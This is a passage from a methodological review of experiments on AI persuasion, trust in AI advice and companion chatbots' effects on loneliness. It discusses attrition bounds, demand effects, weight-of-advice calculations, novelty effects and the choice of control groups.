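The floor is valid only if compliance has disappeared by the follow-up, but compliance could persist in a few ways. For example, participants may remember their last answer and repeat it. Suppose two people start at 50, and one moves to 62 after a persuasive chat while the other stays at 50. If both repeat their previous answer a month later, the 12-point gap will remain, whether or not the person who moved ever believed the argument.

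A participant need only remember the gist of what happened, such as "the AI talked me round on that one". Few people are likely to remember an exact number for months, and many of the participants in Jordan and colleagues' experiments had lost track of their answers within minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues asked people to explain in writing why their ratings had changed, which may have fixed the change in their memory. Writing down reasons may also have strengthened the change, because it gives people arguments for keeping a new opinion. Some of the lasting effect could therefore come from the questionnaire instead of the conversation.

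People may still report a changed attitude a month after a chat because they remember, or want to defend, the answer they gave right after it. Researchers could test this by having a random half of the participants skip the questions immediately after the chat. If the effect a month later was the same in both halves, remembered answers would be an unlikely explanation.

A follow-up invitation from the same research team, on the same platform and with the same questions, can also remind participants what the earlier session was about and which answer the persuader wanted. In *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), Broockman and Kalla avoided this problem by measuring voters' attitudes before and after a door-to-door canvasser's visit through an online survey that appeared unrelated to the visit. AI researchers could similarly place the attitude question in a longer survey under another name,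 months after the conversation, but they would need to consider whether participants had agreed to this concealment.

The debriefing may have the opposite influence. Hackenburg and colleagues debriefed participants at the end of the first session, so the 36–42% may understate how much of the effect would last in an ordinary chatbot user, who gets no debriefing. Researchers could measure the debriefing's influence by delaying it until after the follow-up for a randomly chosen half of participants, but they may be reluctant to leave people misinformed for a month if the AI made false claims.

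### When people don't come back

Many more participants drop out before a follow-up than during a single session. In the US voter study, 2,457 people completed the first questions, 2,306 finished the conversation and final questions, and 1,936 returned about six weeks later. In the first three experiments with expert persuaders, just over two-thirds of participants returned for the follow-up.

That leaves more room for differential attrition. Researchers can't know what the missing people would have answered, but they can work out how much difference the missing answers could make. A common method is to calculate Lee bounds, named after the economist David Lee. For example, a trial might have 1,000 people in each group and measure whether they support a policy three months later.

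| | Returned | Support the policy | Share of those who returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive conversation | 700 | 385 | 55% |
| Control conversation | 770 | 385 | 50% |

The persuasive conversation appears to have raised support by 5 percentage points. But 70 more people returned from the control group than from the persuasion group. These extra 70 may be people who would have been annoyed by the persuasive AI and not come back. To make the groups comparable, the researchers need to remove them from the control group, but they don't know who they are.

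They therefore calculate the effect at both extremes. If all 70 were supporters, 315 of the remaining 700 support the policy (45%), and the effect is 10 points. If all 70 were opponents, 385 of the remaining 700 support it (55%), and the effect is zero. The bounds are 0 and 10 points, so this trial could not establish that any effect had lasted.

A smaller gap in return rates gives much tighter bounds. If 714 people had returned from the control group and 357 of them supported the policy, there would be 14 people to remove. The bounds would then be 4 and 6 points, even though almost 30% of each group was still missing.

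This method assumes that the treatment affects people's willingness to return in only one direction. If the persuasive AI drove some people away but made others more willing to return, the returning groups could differ even if their return rates were equal, and the bounds would not account for this. The result also applies only to people who would have returned whichever conversation they had. To cover everyone, researchers would have to allow for every possible answer from each missing person. In the first version of the example, the effect could then lie anywhere between −23 and +30 points, a range too wide to be useful.

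A simpler check is to assume that the missing people did not change. Hackenburg and colleagues did this for the 2–4% of people who left their trials between assignment and the final questions. They replaced each missing answer with the person's original rating, and their main results stayed much the same. The assumption makes more difference in a long follow-up. In the study of expert persuaders, the average lasting effect would be about 1.3 points instead of 1.9 if nobody who failed to return had kept any of the change.

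*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* did calculate bounds for its follow-up. It reports that people returned at similar rates after talking with AI and human persuaders, and that the AI's lead over humans held up under bounding. This supports the 1.5-point lead. The 1.9 points come from comparing the AI with the control conversation, and similar return rates for AI and human persuaders don't rule out bias from dropout in that comparison.

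Lin and colleagues found no significant difference in return rates between people who had talked with the pro-Harris AI and those who had talked with the pro-Trump AI, though the margin of error allows a gap of up to about 4 percentage points. They also could not tell when people had left during the conversation, because their software saved only completed chats. A referee had asked about this because people who stay to the end may be the ones who like talking with an AI.

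### What the follow-up measures

The charity experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* measured a decision instead of an opinion. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 professional canvassers whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years, or with an AI about an unrelated topic. Compared with the unrelated conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and Claude by 21.3p.

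About four and a half months later, participants received another £1 and made a new choice. People who had talked with Claude now gave 1.4p more than those who had talked with a canvasser, with a margin of error from 2.2p less to 5.0p more. The gap was no longer detectable, but some of it may have remained. A quarter of the original 14.7p gap could have persisted, while the follow-up rules out much more than a third.

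A second donation is also a different kind of measure from a repeated opinion question. Someone who still thinks highly of the charity may not give again because they feel they have already done their share. Someone else may have given the first time because a persuasive partner had just asked and the researchers had provided the money a few minutes earlier. Either explanation could account for the disappearance of the effect, just as with opinions.

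A measure that holds steady is not always better evidence than one that fades. After a friendly conversation about disagreement, a person might rate themselves as more open-minded, and give the same rating two weeks later because they still like that description of themselves. The score would show perfect retention even if they listened to their opponents no better than before. People can easily keep rating themselves highly on a flattering quality because nothing in daily life forces them to check whether the rating is accurate.

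The lasting effect may also be narrower than it appears. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025) followed people for four weeks while they judged whether news items were real and discussed them with an AI. The conversations corrected false beliefs but did not make people better at spotting new falsehoods on their own. A follow-up that repeated only the original items would have made the conversations look successful.

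## Studies that measure what people do as well as what they say

A participant who wants to be agreeable can easily move a rating slider without meaning much by it, so some researchers have also measured behaviour. Behavioural outcomes matter in their own right, because most worries about AI influence concern what people end up doing. They are also harder to fake than a rating, though how much harder depends on the action.

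### Signing petitions and giving money

Kobi Hackenburg, who led the UK policy trials, also ran two large experiments on political action. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. Participants rated their support for a petition and for the organisation behind it, then chatted with an AI for about seven minutes. The researchers told the AI to get a signature without revealing that aim. A control group chatted about a neutral topic such as recycling or fluoride.

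Everyone then rated their support again and had the chance to sign. To sign, they had to enter their first name, last name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation, and press a button. Anyone who gave up partway counted as not having signed.

The persuasive chat raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The first experiment also included three other behaviours.

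| Outcome in the first experiment | Effect of the persuasive chat |
|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 percentage points |
| Left money they had raised with the organisation instead of switching it to another charity | +11.3 percentage points |
| Share of their own bonus donated | +4.9 percentage points (8p) |
| Clicks in a dull task that raised 3p per click, up to 100 clicks | +2.3 clicks |

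The effects were smaller where participants had to give up their own money or effort. The effect on clicks also stopped being statistically significant when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty. Such demands put off people who are convinced as well as people who are only being polite, so the smaller effects don't show that the signatures were insincere. But they do make the effect on signing a poor guide to how far a chat would change more demanding behaviour.

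In the second experiment, participants who had the persuasive chat were also 6.1 percentage points more likely to direct 25p to the organisation. Their support rose by only 0.15 SD for the petition and 0.18 SD for the organisation. A study that measured only opinions would have recorded a modest effect and missed a large change in signing.

### Do the chats that change minds also change behaviour?

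Hackenburg and colleagues varied the AI model and its instructions, so they could check whether the versions that most increased support also produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Neither differs reliably from zero. The researchers conclude that studies comparing AI persuaders on attitudes alone may mislead readers about behaviour.

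These correlations are weak evidence that no link exists. Each is based on only 8 or 15 points, and each point is an estimate with random error, which pulls a correlation towards zero:

> expected correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of attitude effects × reliability of signing effects)

Reliability is the share of the variation in estimated effects between versions that reflects real differences. In the first experiment, each version had about 430 participants. If a third of them signed, each estimated effect would have a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. If the true effects had an SD of 2 points, the reliability of the signing effects would be 2² / (2² + 2.3²), or 0.43. If the attitude effects had a reliability of 0.9, a true correlation of 0.5 would produce an observed correlation of about 0.31 on average. With 15 versions, the observed correlation would be 0.05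 or lower about one time in six.

The second experiment had about 1,000 people per strategy, so its estimates were more reliable. The test for differences in signing among the eight strategies gave a statistic of 22.4, compared with about 7 expected by chance, which puts the reliability at roughly (22.4 − 7) / 22.4, or 0.69. But the correlation is still uncertain, because there were only eight strategies and their effects on signing all fell between 16.2 and 23.7 points. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.60 to 0.79, compared with −0.47 to 0.55 in the first experiment.

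Combining the two experiments gives an interval of about −0.37 to 0.51 for the link between attitude effects and signing effects, before any correction for random error. A near-perfect link is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible.

The effects of giving people facts are better evidence of a gap between attitudes and actions. In the first experiment, instructing the AI to provide information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 for randomly chosen persuasion instructions. The effects on signing were nearly the same, at 12 and 13 points. In the second, the information strategy was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at producing signatures. It still raised signing by 16 points, compared with an average of 20 for the other seven strategies. About 1,000 people were in the information group and 7,000 in the others, so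 the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The versions that people said taught them the most also changed their attitudes the most (r = 0.87 in the first experiment and 0.85 in the second), but they did not produce more signatures (r = −0.15 and −0.16). Some of the link with attitudes may arise because both were measured by questionnaire, and enjoying a chat could raise all of a person's ratings. In the charity experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, participants rated Claude above human canvassers on all 14 questions about seven persuasion techniques, although Claude had instructions to use only one of the techniques. The researchers suggest that the ratings partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

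The two effects also came from different people. Attitudes changed mainly among participants who had not already supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who had. Hackenburg and colleagues report that a robustness check indicates that a ceiling effect, in which supporters who start at 7 on a 7-point scale have no room to move up, does not explain this pattern. They draw on a distinction in political science between persuasion, which changes minds, and mobilisation, which gets people who already agree to act.

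If they are right, a weak correlation is unsurprising. A chat full of facts could persuade sceptics who still won't sign, while a chat that asks for a promise could get signatures from people whose opinions hardly change. However, this analysis was exploratory, and the correlations don't show whether the people whose views changed were the ones who signed, because each point is an average over hundreds of people.

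### Why a signature can still reflect demand

Participants saw the petition minutes after an AI had argued for it, in a study that was paying them. Anyone who guessed that the researchers wanted signatures could sign with an email address and unsubscribe later. Comparison with the control group doesn't remove this demand effect, because the control group heard no appeal. Using real money doesn't remove it either, since de Quidt and colleagues found that demand cues shifted small real payments about as much as hypothetical ones.

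Some compliance is a real effect of the conversation. In one of the eight strategies, the AI led participants step by step from shared values to an explicit promise, and signing rose by 20.6 points. People who sign to keep a promise to a chatbot would feel the same pressure outside a study, unlike people who sign to help the researchers, but the two groups can't be told apart in the data.

Comparing two persuaders who make the same request helps to separate these motives, as it does with opinions. A wish to oblige the researchers could explain Claude's lead over the canvassers in the charity experiment only if that wish was stronger after people talked with Claude than after they talked with a canvasser.

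Behavioural outcomes differ in how well they resist demand. The table runs from the least resistant to the most.

| Outcome | Example | How demand could still affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice within the survey | Directing 25p of the researchers' money to a charity | The choice is free, and the researchers see it |
| Costly action within the survey | Giving up part of a bonus | The sum is small, and the researchers have just provided it |
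| Action on a separate site | Signing on a campaign's own website | The study sent the person there |
| Later action in another setting | Responding to a charity's ordinary appeal weeks afterwards | The person may connect the appeal with the study |
| Administrative records | Official records of who voted | Someone would have to remember the study and act for its sake |

The petition experiments fall between the second and third rows, because the signatures went to a real campaign but the form opened as a pop-up inside the survey. In the charity experiment, participants made the second donation choice months later, when the effect was no longer detectable, but they still made it in a survey by the same researchers.

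Measuring behaviour far removed from the study protects better against demand effects, but it usually requires more participants because effects on such behaviour tend to be small. If half of people would act anyway, researchers need about 240 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 12.8-percentage-point effect, but about 39,000 per group for a one-point effect. Administrative records also make dropout much less of a problem, because they cover people who ignore the follow-up survey.

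### Saying that you trust an AI, and following its advice

Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire, while reliance is a behaviour, the tendency to follow a system's advice. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), on AI systems that explain their outputs, argued for distinguishing the two because questionnaires may not capture what people do. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), a review of research on automation, found that the average correlation between how much people trusted a system and how much they depended on it was quite low.

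Newer studies of AI advice have found links of very different strength between what people say and what they do. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* tested three questionnaires on 146 people who had disagreed with an AI about how urgently a patient needed care. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, 410 people answered general knowledge questions and could change their answers after seeing advice. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* examined dermatologists.

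| Task | What the trust questions covered | Correlation with reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Health triage | AI health advice | 0.35 |
| Health triage | Automated systems | 0.24 |
| Health triage | General propensity to trust | 0.07 |
| General knowledge | The language model on this task | 0.58 |
| General knowledge | The language model in general | 0.41 |
| Dermatology | The AI system | 0.24 |

Answers to questions about the specific advice predicted reliance better than answers to general questions. Even with the strongest correlation, 0.58, trust scores accounted for only about a third of the variation in how often people followed the advice. With a correlation of 0.24, they accounted for about 6%. The 0.58 may also be too high, because people answered the trust questions at the end, and someone who had just accepted most of the advice might have said they trusted the model in order to be consistent.

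*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) tested whether people trust and rely on a chatbot more when it is warmer or more personalised. Trust in the AI's competence was the only dimension of trust that predicted whether people followed it.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap between ratings and behaviour. In the first experiment, students answered reasoning questions, discussed five of them with an AI and gave new answers. For one group, the AI argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations, and the students learned the correct answer every time. On the fifth question, 61% still switched to the AI's answer, although the group later rated their willingness to follow its advice in real life at only 2.5 out of 7.

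The 61% overstates the AI's influence. The researchers chose a fifth question that each student was unsure about, and they estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, which leaves about 21 percentage points for the AI. The 40% is uncertain because the researchers estimated it from the students' confidence ratings instead of measuring it in a group that answered twice without advice. The students also rated their trust after learning whether the AI's fifth answer was correct, a result that some of them may not have foreseen when they followed its advice.

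High trust may also not show up in behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. People rated the AI 0.92 SD more trustworthy than the human advisers. Average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and the differences were not statistically significant.

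The paper's full title adds that neither kind of advice changes behaviour, but the data cannot establish that. Compared with no advice, AI advice could plausibly have lowered the average donation by about £10 or raised it by £1. When the AI and human advisers named an amount, they suggested nearly the same one (£36.70 for the AI and £35.90 for the humans), so trusting one more than the other could make little difference to the average donation. Unlike the AI in the petition experiments, this AI was not instructed to push people towards a larger or smaller gift.

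People in both advice groups stated a provisional amount before their conversation, but people in the control group did not. Any difference between the advice groups and the control group therefore combines the effect of advice with the effect of stating an amount beforehand. A better control group would state a provisional amount, chat about something else and then decide.

Studies that measure trust before and after an intervention also need a control group. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, trust in AI fell from 5.13 to 4.70 out of 7 among people who did the training exercise, but it also fell from 4.91 to 4.54 among people who watched a video on the history of AI instead. Without that comparison group, the first fall would have looked like an effect of the exercise. The groups did differ in their behaviour, as the odds of paying the AI or choosing the hotel it promoted were 42% lower after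 the exercise than after the video.

### Weight of advice

When advice is a number, researchers can measure how far each person moves towards it. The usual procedure has three steps. In *Advice-Taking for Objective Face Age Estimates Relative to Subjective Face Trustworthiness Estimates*, for example, people estimated a stranger's age from a photograph, saw an anonymous piece of advice, and then had a chance to revise their estimate. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the person covers:

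> weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

If someone answers 40, receives advice of 60 and settles on 50, the weight is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. In a forecasting experiment reported in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), the average weight was 0.41 for advice from a personal AI and 0.44 for advice from a human expert.

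The weight of advice describes behaviour, but it is also a pre-post measure. People may change an answer because they have a second chance to think about it, and regression to the mean can also move it, as in Yu and Chen's experiment with faces. Suppose people who first say 40 average 44 when asked again without advice. Then 4 of the 10 points in the example above would have happened anyway, and the advice would account for the other 6, a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.5. Researchers can measure this drift by assigning advice to a control group without showing it and calculating the same ratio.

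The ratio can also take extreme values when the advice is close to the first answer. Someone who moves from 58 to 61 after advice of 60 gets a weight of 1.5, and someone who moves to 55 gets −1.5. The forecasting researchers therefore excluded cases where the advice was less than five units from the first answer, and set weights below 0 to 0 and weights above 1 to 1.

That second step can make advice appear to have influence when it had none. Suppose people start at 40, receive advice of 60 and ignore it. When asked again, half of them answer 44 and half answer 36. Their weights are 0.2 and −0.2, which average to zero. Changing the negative weights to 0 raises the average to 0.1. A control group that isn't shown the advice would reveal this error too, if the researchers adjust its weights in the same way.

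### When more trust is an improvement

Whether a rise in trust or reliance is good or bad depends on the system's accuracy. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent AI use, likewise concludes that a trust score alone, high or low, cannot show that someone has good judgment.

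For numerical estimates, it is possible to calculate how much weight a person should give to advice. If the person and the AI are each right on average, and their errors are unrelated, the most accurate combination is

> best weight = person's error variance / (person's error variance + AI's error variance)

If the person and the AI are equally accurate, the best weight to give the AI's estimate is 0.5. If the AI's typical error is half the person's, the best weight is 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8. If it is twice the person's, the best weight is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. An intervention that raised an observed weight of 0.41 to 0.6 would therefore help people when the best weight is 0.8, because 0.41 is too low, and harm them when it is 0.2, because 0.41 is already too high.

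In the general knowledge study, people's first answers were right 62.7% of the time and the advice was right 62.5%. They reversed 58% of the answers that conflicted with the advice, but their final accuracy was 63.1%, not detectably better than before. Trusting the advice more would have changed more answers but probably not made them more accurate. Dermatologists who trusted the AI more accepted more of its correct advice, but were also less likely to keep their own correct judgment when the AI was wrong.

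People also find it hard to learn how accurate an AI is from conversation alone. Jones and colleagues repeated their experiment without telling students the correct answers. On the fifth question, the AI persuaded students 90% of the time if its earlier answers had all been right and 89% of the time if they had all been wrong, even though students suspected that the AI with the wrong answers made more mistakes.

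Accurate feedback helped people avoid a bad adviser, but it also made them more likely to be misled when a good one was wrong. In the last conversation of a later experiment, the AI argued against a correct answer that the student had given with high confidence. Among students who had received feedback, 67% gave in to an AI that had always been right, compared with 21% for an AI that had always been wrong.

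## Trials lasting weeks that measure loneliness, dependence and wellbeing

Loneliness and dependence usually take weeks to build up or ease, whereas a person can change their rating of an argument in ten minutes. People tend to say they feel less lonely after fifteen minutes with a friendly companion chatbot, but in most trials lasting two to four weeks, researchers have found little or no lasting change. These results seem to conflict partly because of the difference in time and partly because of what the comparison group was doing.

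### Relief after a single session

De Freitas and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, had people rate their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after 15 minutes of chatting with a companion bot built on GPT-3, chatting with another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. The group that did nothing was told to stay away from devices, people and pets. Loneliness fell by 6.8 points among people who chatted with the bot. The table compares that fall with the changes in the other groups.

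| Activity of the comparison group | Change in its loneliness | Bot's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | +4.9 | 11.7 |
| Watching YouTube | −3.1 | 3.7 |
| Chatting with a person | −7.1 | −0.4 |

The bot's advantage over doing nothing was 11.7 points, but 4.9 of those points came from the do-nothing group getting lonelier, as people might when left alone with their thoughts. Its advantage over YouTube is uncertain, because the groups had only 37 to 58 people each and the reported test statistics imply a plausible range of about −1 to +8 points. A later version of *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* still ranks the bot above YouTube in its abstract. The researchers had tested each group's change separately, the practice that Campbell and Stanley criticised, and the fall in loneliness was significant with the bot but not quite significant with YouTube.

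In a larger experiment with 1,381 people, De Freitas and colleagues compared three chatbots built on the same GPT-4 model. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with a caring companion and by 2.1 with a formal assistant, but rose by 0.5 with a bot limited to arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar. Spending fifteen minutes with a bot that can't chat may well be irritating, so the 9.2-point gap between the companion and this bot probably overstates the companion's benefit. The 6.6-point gap between the companion and the assistant is a better estimate of what warmth adds.

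The researchers then compared the companion with the limited bot again, this time without asking about loneliness beforehand. The companion group ended 11.3 points less lonely than the limited-bot group, so the first questionnaire can't have created the effect. The gap in the earlier experiment was 9.6 points. The difference between the two gaps is well within chance, though it is in the same direction as the one Jordan and colleagues found for survey experiments.

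In a week-long trial by De Freitas and colleagues, people chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes a day, and their average loneliness score fell from 36.6 before a session to 30.7 after it. The trial also gives early evidence on whether this relief builds up over days. Loneliness fell by about 0.9 points a day in the chatbot group and by about 1.4 in a control group that only rated its loneliness once a day. The team suggests that the daily questions may have felt like someone checking in.

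They reported that the chatbot group was less lonely than the control group, but they used ratings that people gave just after a chat. Ratings from just before each chat are a better measure of lasting relief. The published model implies a control group average of about 36, close to the chatbot group's 36.6 before a session. People with a chatbot therefore seem to have been about as lonely before each day's chat as people without one. The abstract of the later version describes the benefit as "momentary reductions in loneliness after use", which fits these numbers.

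Dropout was also higher with the chatbot, at 23% compared with 14%. De Freitas and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect the change from before to after a chat, since that involves only one group. But dropout could still affect that change if the people who left were the ones who felt no better afterwards. De Freitas and colleagues found similar results when they included the dropouts' available answers.

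### Is the effect wearing off?

The largest drop in the week-long trial came on the first day, and the later drops were smaller and roughly equal. A novelty effect, which fades as a system stops being new, would produce this pattern. Researchers who put robots in homes and schools saw this problem long before chatbots were common. Children may crowd around a robot in its first days and ignore it a few weeks later, so a short trial mostly measures curiosity. Other effects may grow, because people need time to form a relationship.

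Researchers can let the novelty of a chatbot wear off before the experiment begins by adding a run-in period. Everyone uses the chatbot for a few weeks, and the researchers then randomly assign people to continue, stop or switch to another version. One political field experiment had a four-week run-in. However, people who dislike the chatbot may leave during the run-in, so the results apply only to those who stay.

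Researchers can also measure the outcome several times. A single final questionnaire can't reveal whether an effect is growing or fading. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a six-week randomised trial of a wellbeing app called Flourish, the researchers compared the groups at weeks 2, 4 and 6 and expected the app's advantage to grow. The usual analysis fits a model like this one, in which *treated* is 1 for the treatment group and 0 for the control group, and the first session counts as session 0:

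> rating = a + b × treated + c × session + d × (treated × session)

Here *b* is the gap between the groups at the first session, and *c* is the drift that both groups share, including any boredom with the questionnaire. The interaction of treatment with time, *d*, is the change in the gap from one session to the next. If *b* is positive and *d* is negative, the effect is fading.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. The gap shrank by about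 0.36 points per session, leaving about 4 points by the twentieth (11 − 0.36 × 19).

Fading novelty explains only part of why the gap in ratings narrowed. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points a session, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19. About half of the narrowing therefore came from people growing to like an AI that had seemed dull at first. This matters for developers who train chatbots on ratings of single conversations, because the warm versions had their largest advantage in the first conversation.

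*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a shorter trial, analysed data from 992 people who had discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot remembered earlier conversations in one group, had a profile of the user from a questionnaire in another, and had no personal information in the third. Ratings of closeness to the chatbot rose by about 0.15 points a session in all three groups, and ratings of its competence and usefulness rose by nearly as much.

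Akbulut and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure mattered more than personalisation. Random assignment supports their conclusion about personalisation but not about exposure, because everyone had the same number of chats. The rise is a before-and-after change, so answering the same questions five times, or growing comfortable with the study, could have contributed to it. Testing the effect of exposure would require another group that chatted only on the first and last days.

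The trial also shows why researchers should look at the first session separately. After one conversation, people whose chatbot was meant to remember them were less inclined to take its advice than the control group, although it had nothing to remember yet. Akbulut and colleagues think the cause may be the instructions for personalising replies, which the control chatbot did not have. If they had looked only at the five-day average, they might have attributed the difference to memory.

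Comparing new users with established ones is a quicker way to check for novelty effects, but established users are the people who chose to stay. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for talking with AI characters, and 439 of them answered a second survey about a year later. Of those 439, 108 had stopped using chatbots. A survey restricted to current users would have missed those 108, and probably many of the 743 who did not answer the second survey.

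### Attachment that grows while enjoyment fades

Dependence may change differently from enjoyment over time. Kirk and colleagues asked participants each Friday how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished. People who used warm versions of the AI scored 6 points higher on average than people who used cold ones. Sadness also rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions, even though people felt less understood by the AI as the month went on.

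The rise over time is hard to interpret because most of it came in the last week. The wording was the same every Friday, but on the fourth Friday participants were answering about a larger loss, because the conversations were ending permanently rather than stopping until Monday. The 6-point difference between the warm and cold versions is stronger evidence, since everyone faced the same ending.

The researchers also sorted people by whether their enjoyment and their sadness at parting were rising or falling. They found that 23% liked the AI less over time but wanted it more, and called this a signal of dependency. But about a quarter of people would show this pattern even if both trends were unrelated random noise. A comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative, and it suggests one additional person with this pattern for every 23 who had a warm version instead of a cold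 one. That estimate is uncertain because it only just passes a one-sided test, which counts only an increase.

At the end of the month, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were about half as high after a single conversation, but those participants were in a separate study, and people were not randomly assigned between the two. Within the month-long trial, the average difference in goodbyes between warm and cold versions of the AI was not significant, partly because many participants also said goodbye to the coldest version. They felt worse after doing so, which suggests that a goodbye may not always signal affection.

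### A chatbot, a stranger or a journal

Two trials compared a chatbot with activities that did not involve AI. Li (2025), in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, recruited 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, the students either exchanged daily messages with a supportive chatbot called Sam or a randomly chosen fellow student, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. They completed the UCLA Loneliness Scale beforehand and on day 15.

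404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a peer, and by about 2% both among those who talked to the chatbot Sam and among those who kept a journal. Without the journal group, a reader might have credited Sam with the 2% drop. The journal group controls for the daily routine, the repeated questions and the way new students settle in. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that Sam improved students' mood in the moment more than journaling did. That improvement did not lead to a larger drop in loneliness by the end of the trial.

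Petrova (2026) points out in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that the human pairs met briefly in person before they started texting. A third of the students in that group later exchanged contact details. Some of the benefit may have come from meeting someone on the same campus who could become a friend, which is an advantage of people over chatbots but not an effect of texting alone. Most of the students reported little loneliness to begin with, which left less room for any activity to help.

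Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days on either Replika or word games such as Wordle. They found no significant difference between the groups in loneliness or social health, which they measured with questions about belonging and relationships. On day 7, the Replika group scored higher for wanting company or support, at 1.95 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.46 in the word-game group. The gap was similar on day 14, but the researchers could not detect one on day 21.

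If the trial had lasted only one or two weeks, its main finding might have been that Replika makes people want more company. That effect may have faded as the novelty wore off, or it may have been a chance result. Guingrich and Graziano made about 18 comparisons between the groups, across several measures and times, so we would expect one significant result by chance. Both groups also had long interviews with a researcher about their social lives. Being listened to could have eased everyone's loneliness and made a benefit from Replika harder to detect.

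The right comparison depends on the decision the trial is meant to inform. Someone deciding whether to offer lonely people a chatbot or nothing needs a comparison group that receives nothing. Comparing the chatbot with a journal or a game shows whether it adds anything to a daily activity. Comparing it with a human partner shows what people might lose if it replaced their friends, and comparing it with a second chatbot that differs in only one feature isolates the effect of that feature.

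In Kirk and colleagues' trial, whether emotional conversations appear harmful depends on the comparison group. The trial randomly assigned half of the participants to discuss personal and emotional topics with the AI and the other half to discuss UK policy. After a month, emotional health was 0.06 SD worse in the emotional group than in the policy group. Compared with people in the separate study who had talked with the AI only once, the emotional group was almost the same and the policy group was 0.09 SD better. The researchers suggest that emotional conversations may therefore have been a missed opportunity to improve emotional health rather than a cause of harm, although the comparison with the separate study was not randomised. The published interval for the 0.09 estimate runs from 0.08 to 0.25, which is so lopsided that one of the numbers is probably a misprint.

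Trials that recruit people at a low point have the greatest need for a control group, because regression to the mean and ordinary recovery produce improvement by themselves. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) randomly assigned half of its participants, all of whom had been through a breakup, to one session with a chatbot and the other half to questionnaires only. The main outcome was distress a week later. The control group accounts for heartbreak easing with time, but not for the expectation of feeling better, since only the chatbot group received help.

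The researchers later added a one-month questionnaire for people who had finished all the first-day tasks, which for the chatbot group included the whole conversation. This excluded anyone who quit the conversation partway, but not the people in the control group who would have quit if they had been given the chatbot. The two groups might therefore no longer be comparable, even if everyone eligible answered the questionnaire.

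### Why heavy users tend to do worse

Another four-week trial of how chatbot features affect loneliness had no group without a chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 981 people to one of nine combinations of chatbot format (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and conversation type (open-ended, personal or non-personal). The researchers detected no significant effect of the assigned combinations on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the AI or problematic use. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever combination they had.

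The account above is the revised one. The first version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported differences between the assigned conditions, and 404 Media quoted its finding that some kinds of use "initially appeared beneficial in mitigating loneliness". News reports based on that version may describe effects that the later abstract does not support. Fang and colleagues also acknowledged that, because the trial had no chatbot-free group, the time of year or regression to the mean could explain changes that all the groups shared.

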